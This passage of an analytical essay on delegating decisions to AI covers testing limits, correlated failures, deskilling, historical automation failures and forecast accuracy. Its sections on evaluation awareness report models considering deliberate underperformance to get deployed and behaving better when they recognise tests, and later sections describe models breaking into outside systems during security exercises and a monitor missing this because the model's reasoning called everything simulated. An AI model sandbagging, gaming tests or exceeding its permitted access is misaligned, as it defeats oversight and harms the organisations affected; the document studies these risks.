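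Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the equivalent test would need only about four million miles without an injury. The safer a system is, the more miles it takes to demonstrate its safety. Kalra and Paddock called for other ways of demonstrating safety and for regulations that can change as the technology does, but they did not conclude that driverless cars should stay off the roads.

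### Copies of one model fail together

The rule of three requires independent trials, and AI test cases often aren't independent. Suppose the office's 10,000 test cases consist of 50 situations with 200 variants each, and the program gets either every variant of a situation right or every variant wrong. The office then has only 50 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 6% instead of 0.03%.

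Dependence also makes failures more likely to happen together once the program is in use. Suppose 100 housing offices each have a 1% chance per year of a serious program breakdown, so that on average one office a year has one. If the offices use unrelated programs, the chance of ten or more breakdowns in the same year is below one in a million. If they all use the same model, and it breaks down everywhere or nowhere, there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 fail together. A shared pool of experienced officers could rescue one office but not 100. With the shared model, a one-year trial across all 100 offices would have a 99% chance of ending without any breakdown, and the ministry might mistake this for 100 independent successes.

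Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can spread to all of them. Buying from a second supplier may help less than expected, because models developed separately by different companies can still process information in similar ways.

Shared models also have the advantage that when one office discovers a fault, the supplier can repair it for everyone, whereas 100 different programs would each need a separate investigation. This helps most with faults that appear quickly and in one place first.

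### Effects slower than the trial

A trial of a few weeks cannot show an effect that takes years. Suppose officers judge 85% of difficult cases correctly when the program arrives, and their accuracy then falls by two percentage points a year through deskilling. In a twelve-week trial it falls by less than half a point. If the office tests them on 500 cases before the trial and 500 after it, chance alone will typically shift the difference by about 2.3 points, enough to hide the loss. The office would need about 94,000 cases each time to have an 80% chance of detecting it. After five years the loss is ten points, and 500 cases each time would be enough to show it clearly.

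That calculation assumes that skill fades steadily. If officers keep their judgement for two years and then begin to lose it, a twelve-week trial would not detect the loss, however many cases it included.

More money can shorten a test for rare failures, but not a test for failures that develop slowly. Kalra and Paddock's 12.5-year test would take one year with 1,250 cars, because miles driven by different cars can be added together. But a thousand offices that each delegate decisions for one month give 83 years of combined experience and no evidence about what happens after the first month.

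AI models can be replaced before a longer trial ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and by early September the company was reporting tests of a successor, Mythos 5.1. A five-year trial would produce error rates for a program that nobody used any more. Its findings on deskilling would probably stay useful longer, because officers lose practice in much the same way whichever version decides for them. But few people have started such studies. Bengio and colleagues find little long-term research on how sustained use of chatbots affects people's autonomy, though early studies are appearing.

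Short trials miss slow benefits as well. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, argue that looking only at how safe automated cars are when introduced may overlook later effects, including larger gains that follow from small early risks. A housing program that is slightly worse than officers in its first month could be much better by its fifth year, so a twelve-week trial is weak evidence for or against it.

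### A capable delegate meets different problems

Testers usually draw on cases that people have already handled, but a machine that takes over the work may face different ones. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes this change with two probability distributions. μ_self gives the probability of each kind of problem if the principal (the person or organisation considering delegation) goes on deciding, and μ_delegate gives the probabilities if the delegate decides. They differ because of the delegate's "reach", meaning the options and situations open to it. For instance, an AI system might enter high-stakes automated negotiations that its principal would never have faced.

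Herrmann and colleagues score a decision-maker by the expected losses from wrong decisions minus the expected gains from right ones, so a lower score is better. The principal should delegate if

S(delegate, μ_delegate) ≤ S(principal, μ_self)

In one example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice and Bob choose whether to open boxes that contain gains or losses. They have the same beliefs and aims, and both open a box if its average content is not negative. Alice can reach three boxes, and Bob can reach those three plus two more that hold only gains. Alice's score is 2.56 − 2.67 = −0.11, and Bob's is 1.53 − 3.10 = −1.57. Bob's judgement is no better than Alice's, but she should delegate to him because he faces better problems. Herrmann and colleagues add that greater reach can also make things much worse.

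The housing office's program might get 1% of routine claims wrong and 20% of disputes with landlords. If disputes make up 2% of the officers' old files, a test on those files gives an error rate of about 1.4%. Once the program is in use, landlords might notice that it answers within seconds and start to contest far more decisions. If disputes rise to 25% of its cases, its error rate rises to 5.75%, although nobody has changed the program.

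The office learns the new mix of cases only by delegating, so it cannot correct for that mix in advance by giving disputes more weight in the test, and old files contain no examples of problems that officers never had. The upper bound from the rule of three also applies only to the mix of cases in the test.

For the same reason, success in one kind of work is a poor basis for delegating another. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal should delegate every possible decision only if the delegate's values are almost perfectly aligned with the principal's and the principal trusts its judgement. The requirement is much weaker for a particular kind of decision, where delegation can be worthwhile even if the delegate's aims differ somewhat, provided it is accurate enough or has good enough options. The proof assumes that both sides maximise expected utility, which real people and AI systems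 do only roughly. The scoring method covers only choices between accepting and rejecting a gamble.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

Unlike a fixed rule, which treats a test file like any other, a language model can respond to signs that a case is artificial and may then behave differently. Bengio and colleagues reproduce reasoning in which o3, an OpenAI model, raises the possibility that its task is a test and considers doing badly on purpose to get deployed. In some experiments, models scored lower on ability tests when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

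*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests by giving them transcripts from 413 tests and 333 real uses and asking which were which. It reports AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than that company's older ones.

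Some of this may reflect other differences between the transcripts. Which model produced a real-use transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, and Li and colleagues adjusted for this. They measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted and act on it.

The evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it was less likely to mention being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to take harmful actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a difference of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests in test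 and deployment settings. In another study it cites, models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test.

Counting how often models mention being tested misses cases where they recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that it differed between test prompts and real ones in all six. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that what models learn about tests in training may also make them act more safely, even when they don't mention a test.

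If a model behaves better in tests, more testing won't correct the result. Suppose it does something harmful in 1% of real cases but in only 0.1% of the cases it recognises as tests, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers will measure a rate of 0.19%, about a fifth of the true rate. Using a million test cases instead of a thousand would only give them a more precise estimate of that 0.19%.

Developers can make tests more realistic and check whether they have succeeded. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentioned being tested during its developers' safety tests with how often it did so in real traffic. The rates were similar, except in tests of attempts to get round its safeguards. The report acknowledges that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

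Realistic tests are hardest to build for new kinds of delegation. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models. A model with this information could reasonably infer from the task alone that it might be in a test. Testers can use real files to imitate ordinary rent claims fairly well, but they have no real examples to copy for decisions that organisations have never delegated.

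### Models that treated the real world as a test

Models have also made the opposite mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

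Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents to such mistaken beliefs, but after replaying parts of the records with changes, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Stronger evidence that its surroundings were real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised that a company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. Four separate runs of Opus 4.7 made this mistake about the same company, as one might expect from copies. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one.

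Earlier tests had not revealed this problem. In the June system card, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and better than that of most earlier Claude models. Yet when Anthropic later built a simulated exercise like the ones that had gone wrong, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Anthropic had never before run a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted limits. The rule of three does not account for untested situations like this one, however many other cases a model passes.

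The 82% comes from runs in which an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so it does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. The models that called the exercise a simulation were right. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs. Anthropic credits better training for at least part of the improvement, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognise tests.

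The incidents were also unusual because the exercises called for attacks and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its products. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to a later system card. The harm also occurred quickly, so the case is relevant to how much testers overlook but not to how quickly harm builds up.

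### What tests establish and what real use adds

A test that finds a serious failure proves that the failure can happen, and does so with little harm to anyone. Tests are also good for comparing two versions of a program on the same cases and for measuring common errors, such as wrongly stopped payments. A bad result is therefore a strong reason not to delegate, but a good result justifies a small increase in delegation more easily than a large one.

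In staged use, an organisation hands over a few real decisions, checks the results and then hands over more. After n decisions without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the number of serious failures to expect in the next m similar decisions is about 3m/n. An office with 10,000 such decisions could hand over 3,000 more and expect at most about one serious failure. Staged use also reduces the problem of test awareness, because the tenants are real, and new problems such as the landlords' disputes appear while they are still few. Regulators could make each step depend on the results of the last.

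Gradual deployment can reveal slow harms only if each step lasts long enough for them to appear. If one district delegated decisions for five years while the others kept their officers, deskilling could show up there before the whole country had lost its fallback. Such a trial is slow, and it is closer to learning in a lab than to wide use. Herrmann and colleagues add that people can rely less on trial and error as the stakes rise, because even a single failure may do too much harm.

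Experience of real use can change how much confidence a test result deserves. In March 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a security exercise in January. This doesn't contradict METR's observation, which was about public use, but the seven-month delay shows that incidents can happen without being noticed for some time, which weakens the evidence from a period with no known incidents.

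Anthropic missed the January incident when it first scanned about 141,000 records of its models' activity, because the search had left out a set of relevant records. It later widened the search to some 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

Automatic monitoring can shorten such delays if it does not depend on the model's account of events. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the records of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, apparently because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Newer monitors that can halt a model mid-task caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic had designed them for this kind of escape, and the next failure may be different.

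All these monitors look for harmful actions by the model. They would not detect deskilling, which shows only when officers decide cases without the program. The office also has to find out what became of tenants several years after the program decided their cases, so from the first day it must keep records that a short trial would not need.

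## What was foreseen and what was missed when earlier decisions were automated

Airlines, stock markets and welfare agencies handed decisions to machines long before AI agents existed, so we already have long-run records of who predicted which harms, when the evidence arrived and what people did about it. If people usually named harms years before they happened, ignorance was not the main obstacle to preventing them, which somewhat weakens the argument from ignorance.

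### Cockpit automation

By 1980, autopilots could fly an airliner for most of a journey. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) predicted that pilots would get worse at manual tasks they had once mastered. No accident investigation had yet cited lost flying skill as a factor, so the evidence came from people who trained pilots. Copilots on the most automated jets often moved to older ones to become captains, and instructors noticed that their flying had declined. One training manager wrote that even good copilots had become inactive or complacent after eight or nine months on the automated Lockheed L-1011. The airline doubled part of their training. Many pilots had already started switching the autopilot off to stay in practice.

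Wiener and Curry recognized that skills could fade, but they left open how quickly this happens and how much practice would preserve the skills, so nobody could yet calculate the risk.

They also described a safety device that caused the error it was meant to prevent, a failure its designers had apparently not expected. When one engine of a twin-engined plane fails on take-off, the crew may shut down the other one by mistake. To prevent this, autofeathering automatically turns the dead engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air. On a Swift Aire flight from Los Angeles, a broken hose set off the device on a healthy engine. The crew then shut down the other engine, which was also healthy, and the plane crashed into the Pacific.

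In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why such trouble should be expected in general, with examples mostly from industrial plants. Designers automate because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave those operators the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. The operators must also watch for faults and take over when one occurs. After about half an hour, people can no longer pay proper attention to a display on which very little happens, so the plant needs an alarm, and then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Taking over is even harder than watching, because operators need more skill than usual when something has gone wrong, and their skills have decayed from lack of use.

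Bainbridge also identified problems that practice would not solve. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and uses more information, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. A supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the organisation bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear whether the supervisor should overrule a decision that looks wrong.

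Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice. An organisation looking at its budget would probably cut training as the machine improved.

Bainbridge also came close to predicting when the harm would appear, tying it to a change of generation but not to a year. Former manual operators supervised the automated plants of the early 1980s, which were "riding on their skills". Later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills.

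Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so operators should also learn general strategies. Some faults leave only seconds to respond. Bainbridge wrote that a plant should not be built if there is no reliable automatic response to such faults and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. This argument for holding back rests on a known weakness, so it doesn't need the premise that the long-run effects are unknowable.

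On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. FlightGlobal reports that French investigators found the pilots did not apply the drill for unreliable airspeed, and that shock at the disconnection helps explain their excessive control movements. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds without the pilots mentioning it. The head of the investigating agency called the situation "salvageable", according to The Irish Times' *Air France pilots who crashed lacked training, report finds*.

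The crash resembles what Wiener and Curry warned of 29 years earlier, but it isn't a clear case of lost skill. Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012) notes that the co-pilots had never trained in flying manually at high altitude, so they could hardly have forgotten how. That is closer to Bainbridge's worry about the next generation. The investigators did not blame either the crew or the aircraft.

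People also had a more specific warning of both the kind of harm and its severity, but they acted too late. AVweb reports that Airbus and Air France knew of deficiencies in the probes and began modifying aircraft two days before the crash. The European regulator had confirmed how serious the failure was but chose not to make the change mandatory.

*Expect the Unexpected* (Werfelman, 2012) reports that the investigators made more than two dozen safety recommendations, including mandatory exercises in manual flying. In early 2013, the US aviation regulator also urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often.

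Better evidence about pilots' skills came later, when Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. These results supported the general prediction of skill loss, but the manual skills that had worried Wiener and Curry most had declined less than the ability to work out what was happening. The study was small and did not follow the same pilots over time.

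Meanwhile, flying became much safer. *Airline safety* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that one passenger died for every 750,000 boardings worldwide between 1978 and 1987, compared with one for every 7.9 million between 2008 and 2017. Automation was one reason, alongside better engines, training and air traffic control, but some of its benefits are easy to identify. Wiener and Curry themselves reported a sharp fall in crashes into terrain after Congress required ground-proximity warnings in 1974.

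The researchers of 1980 nevertheless suspected that cockpit automation "may have already passed the point of optimality". The later record suggests that this was too pessimistic, although it cannot show how safe a less automated cockpit would have become. A later NASA paper, *Human factors of the high technology cockpit*, found the new equipment highly reliable but argued that it created opportunities for new and more serious human errors. Reliable equipment can create such opportunities even while total deaths fall. The researchers were better at naming particular harms than at judging whether automation was worth having overall.

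### Automated trading

Pilots' skills faded over years, whereas automated trading can do damage in minutes. To foresee harm that fast, people have to recognise a dangerous arrangement before it fails.

In the 1980s many American investors used "portfolio insurance", a strategy that limited losses by selling stock index futures (contracts that track a basket of shares) as prices fell, in amounts set by a formula. This works for one investor, but if many follow it, their sales push prices down further, which triggers more sales by all of them.

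The economist Sanford Grossman described the danger in a 1987 working paper on program trading, before the crash. If investors bought ordinary options to protect themselves, he argued, other traders could tell from the options' price how many people wanted protection. If investors instead follow a formula for selling, other traders learn of their plans only when the selling starts, so they have not set money aside to buy.

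On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. The presidential inquiry led by Nicholas Brady reported in January 1988 that portfolio insurers had sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares that day. People placed many of these orders by hand, so the problem was as much that many investors followed similar rules as that they used computers. The inquiry recommended "circuit breakers", which halt trading after a large fall, and exchanges introduced them later that year. These circuit breakers halted American share trading four times in March 2020.

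In the crash of 6 May 2010, a large investor used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, according to a joint report published that September by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Each minute, the algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Its designers presumably took high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers.

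If traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, such an algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. Suppose fast automated traders then buy some of these contracts and pass them back and forth until volume reaches 100,000. The algorithm now sells 9,000, even though there are hardly any new buyers. Something like this happened on 6 May. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The sale took around 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

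Trading in individual shares was also disrupted. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their levels moments before, some at a cent and others at $100,000. A five-second pause in futures trading was enough to stop the fall in futures. The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger because the market had not fallen by 10%, and at that time of day even a 10% fall would not have halted trading. Regulators had protected the market against a repeat of the 1987 crash, but this crash was faster, and part of it was confined to individual shares. Within weeks they introduced trading pauses for single shares, and they later added limits on how far a share's price could move.

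The causes are still disputed. The exchange operator CME objected that the large sale was a small part of total volume. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty the following year. It can therefore take years to establish what happened, even when every order has a time stamp.

Regulators had acted before Knight Capital's failure in 2012. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule that required brokers with direct access to markets to have controls against erroneous orders, and firms had to comply from July 2011. On 1 August 2012, Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

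According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight was installing new code on eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched that function on. When 212 customer orders arrived, the old code sent out millions of orders without registering that other firms had already filled them. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which made it worse. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

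The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking the rule. The SEC had foreseen runaway orders in general, though probably not that a forgotten function would be reactivated. It didn't need to foresee the specific cause, because a working limit on the firm's total exposure would have contained the damage anyway. Knight had no such limit linked to the system that sent the orders.

### Automated benefit decisions

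Australia's Robodebt scheme is a much closer match for the housing office. From 2015, the government used a program to look for overpaid welfare recipients. The program took each recipient's annual income from tax records and, if it had no better data, spread that income evenly over the year.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, loses the job and claims benefits for the next six months. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year. The program spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. It then flags the person for hiding income while on benefits and issues a demand for repayment, although every report they made was correct.

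Officers had sometimes used averages before, but they had also asked employers for payslips. The new scheme left it to recipients to prove the program wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages to calculate debts would not comply with the law. The proposal to cabinet nevertheless stated that no new legislation was needed. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal found that such debts had no legal basis. The government did not challenge those decisions in court, where it might have lost publicly, and kept using averages. In 2018, an outside law firm drafted advice that the method was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft. The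 government stopped relying on averages only in November 2019, five years after the first advice, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. The Royal Commission called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". More testing would have made little difference, because the legal fault was visible in the design and newspapers were reporting the complaints by early 2017.

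Officials who took the legal advice seriously could also have estimated the size of the harm, by treating much of the savings target as a forecast of unlawful debts. The 2015 budget expected the wider package of checks to save about A$1.7 billion over five years. The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more.

Michigan had already made a similar mistake. In October 2013, its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a program that looked for fraud by comparing claimants' reports with employers' records. It too spread income evenly, in this case over three months. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they did not answer within ten days, the program could find them guilty of fraud without an officer reviewing the case. Penalties reached four times the amount in dispute. The agency ended fully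 automated fraud findings in 2015, after claimants sued.

Later reviews make it possible to compare decisions with and without human involvement. The most widely quoted figure, 93% wrong, comes from a first review of 22,427 automated findings. Robert Charette's article on MiDAS in IEEE Spectrum (2018) gives the results of a fuller one:

| Fraud findings, October 2013 to 2015 | Number | Share that were wrong |
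|---|---|---|
| By the program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

Human involvement seems to have halved the error rate, and it may have caught most of the program's errors. Suppose the program flags 1,000 people, 850 of them wrongly. If reviewers confirm the 150 correct flags but also confirm 118 of the wrong ones, 44% of their 268 findings will be wrong, as in Michigan, yet they will have caught 732 of the 850 errors, or 86%. This estimate holds only if reviewers received the same mix of cases as the program and never cleared anyone guilty. Michigan did not assign cases at random, so the true effect could be far smaller. Reviewers still helped to accuse about 9,900 people wrongly.

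American legislators had anticipated this kind of harm 25 years before MiDAS. A 1988 federal law required agencies that match computer records to verify a match independently before cutting someone's benefits. The law covers matches involving federal records, so it may not have applied to Michigan's program. Agencies evidently do not always learn from one another's failures. Australia expanded Robodebt in 2016, a year after Michigan had stopped, even though both programs made the same arithmetical mistake.

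### Military targeting

The American armed forces' use of AI in the war on Iran is too recent for a settled account. They relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to officials, the system helped them identify the most important targets and choose weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month.

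On the first day, 28 February 2026, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026) reports that at least 157 people were killed, the vast majority of them children. The school stood on the same block as buildings used by the Revolutionary Guard's navy.

The earliest accounts of the school strike in Iran blamed people. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials and others familiar with the campaign said that analysts had missed or failed to record changes in satellite images and public information about the school. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had looked into whether AI was responsible. Just Security notes that officials considered this unlikely and that the preliminary finding pointed to an outdated entry in the target records.

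The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, explains how the entry stayed out of date. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a note in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input. Government auditors criticised it in 2020, and its replacement was years late.

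Later reports described a larger role for the software. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike That Killed 123 Iranian* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review named reliance on Maven as a contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said AI had helped with targeting but a human had probably made the final decision.

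Some legal scholars don't treat human and machine error as alternatives. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but it sped up action on it and left less opportunity to check it. A Völkerrechtsblog post questions whether investigators can separate human error from systems that shape how people process intelligence. The accounts are partly compatible because analysts could have left the record out of date, Maven could have passed it on, and hurried reviewers could have accepted it. They differ on whether a slower process would have caught the mistake.

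The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. On 7 March, President Trump said without offering evidence that the strike was "done by Iran", according to ProPublica. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, later testified that the strike "correlated" with a US attack. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports the Pentagon's position that the Maven software does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on strikes. In July, lawmakers demanded the inquiry's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The findings were still unpublished on 23 October.

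On the official account, this was not full delegation because a human was in the loop, but the review may not have had a realistic chance of changing the decision. Defense One (2026) argues that Maven lets the targeting process move faster than people can validate its steps. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent on this target, since many teams worked at once and planners had listed fixed sites long before the war. There is also an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested it. There is no public figure for the share of wrong targets that reviewers catch.

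Before Maven was in wide use, the pool of targeting experts who could serve as a fallback had already shrunk, leaving too few to check the faster software. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the project behind Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the work.

There is also a good case that more automation would have prevented the strike. Albergotti points out that an internet search could have revealed the school, and a program can run such a search for every target on a list. Since the strike, the military has made dozens of changes to Maven so that it flags inconsistencies and helps analysts tell civilian buildings from military ones. Maven still cannot correct the official database, and reviewers who come to trust its new warnings may check less carefully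 when none appears.

### Which harms people foresaw

The table sorts ten harms from these cases by what people knew and did before each one.

| Harm | Warning beforehand | What people did with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseen and heeded** | | |
| Another market-wide panic like 1987 | Brady inquiry, 1988 | Exchanges introduced trading halts |
| Pilots' loss of skill | Wiener and Curry, 1980; Bainbridge, 1983 | Some airlines added training; wider changes came after 2009 |
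| **Foreseen and ignored** | | |
| Mass selling by formula, 1987 | Grossman, 1987 | No safeguard before the crash |
| Iced airspeed probes, 2009 | Airbus, Air France and the regulator | Replacement began two days before the crash |
| Knight's runaway orders, 2012 | SEC rule, 2010 | Knight lacked the required controls |
| Robodebt's unlawful debts | Government lawyers, 2014 | The scheme went ahead |
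| MiDAS's false fraud findings | Federal law on similar matches, 1988 | Michigan let the program decide alone |
| Outdated target record, Minab | Analyst's note, 2019; auditors, 2020 | The record stayed unchanged |
| **Not foreseen, as far as is known** | | |
| Autofeathering that led a crew to shut down the working engine | None | |
| An algorithm that sold faster as others passed contracts around, 2010 | None | |

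In eight of the ten cases, someone had named the kind of harm beforehand. Nobody had said when it would happen, and only for Robodebt could officials easily have worked out its size. Kinds of harm therefore seem easier to foresee than their size or timing. In most of these cases the organisation also had the means to act on the warning, which suggests that lack of foresight was a smaller problem than having no reason to listen.

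But the count of eight is generous, because a broad enough warning fits almost any failure. Knight's loss counts as foreseen if the harm is described as "erroneous orders", but not if it is described as "a function abandoned in 2003 starts trading again". Broad warnings can still be useful, since even a general safeguard like a limit on total exposure would have helped Knight, but they are also easier to get right.

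Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war and estimate how likely its possible outcomes had been. Those who had been told the outcome rated it more likely than others did, even when asked to answer as if they did not know. The note about the school in Minab was one of a great many notes about buildings in 2019, though it now seems impossible to overlook. This objection applies less to the warning from Robodebt's lawyers, who were asked about the scheme itself and answered directly.

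The choice of cases is a bigger problem. All four are well known because something went badly wrong, and official investigators look for warnings that were ignored. When an automated system works for decades, nobody holds an inquiry or collects the memos that wrongly predicted its failure. These cases therefore cannot show how often warnings about automation turn out to be right. Measuring that would require recording predictions when organisations first automate a decision, then following the successes as carefully as the failures.

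## How accurate forecasts of AI and its risks have been

Since 2022, several groups have recorded probabilities for future developments in AI, a kind of record that the history of automation lacks. Enough of their questions now have answers to show how accurate the forecasts were. But most of those questions are about what AI can do. Few are about harm, and hardly any are about harm that builds up over years.

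### How to score a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

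In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A forecaster who had given this a 2.3% probability would get a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955, and one who had given it 8.6% would get 0.835. Both scores are poor, since 0 is the best possible score and 1 the worst.

The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the probability is q but reports p, the score they should expect is

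q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters who exaggerate or hedge make their own expected score worse.

One bad score proves little, because events with a probability of 2.3% happen about once in 43 times. Forecasters need many questions to show their skill, especially when the probabilities are small. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 3%, and it doesn't happen. They score 0.0001 and 0.0009, which is practically a tie. By the rule of three, it would take about 100 independent questions of this kind, all ending without a catastrophe, to rule out the 3% estimate.

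### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

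Superforecasters and experts disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave 12%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. Few of the participants changed their minds after months of debate.

Nobody can score those answers yet, but the organisers also asked short-range questions, and by 2025 they knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that came true. The Brier scores below treat each result as a yes-or-no event.

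| Result | Superforecasters | Score | Experts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
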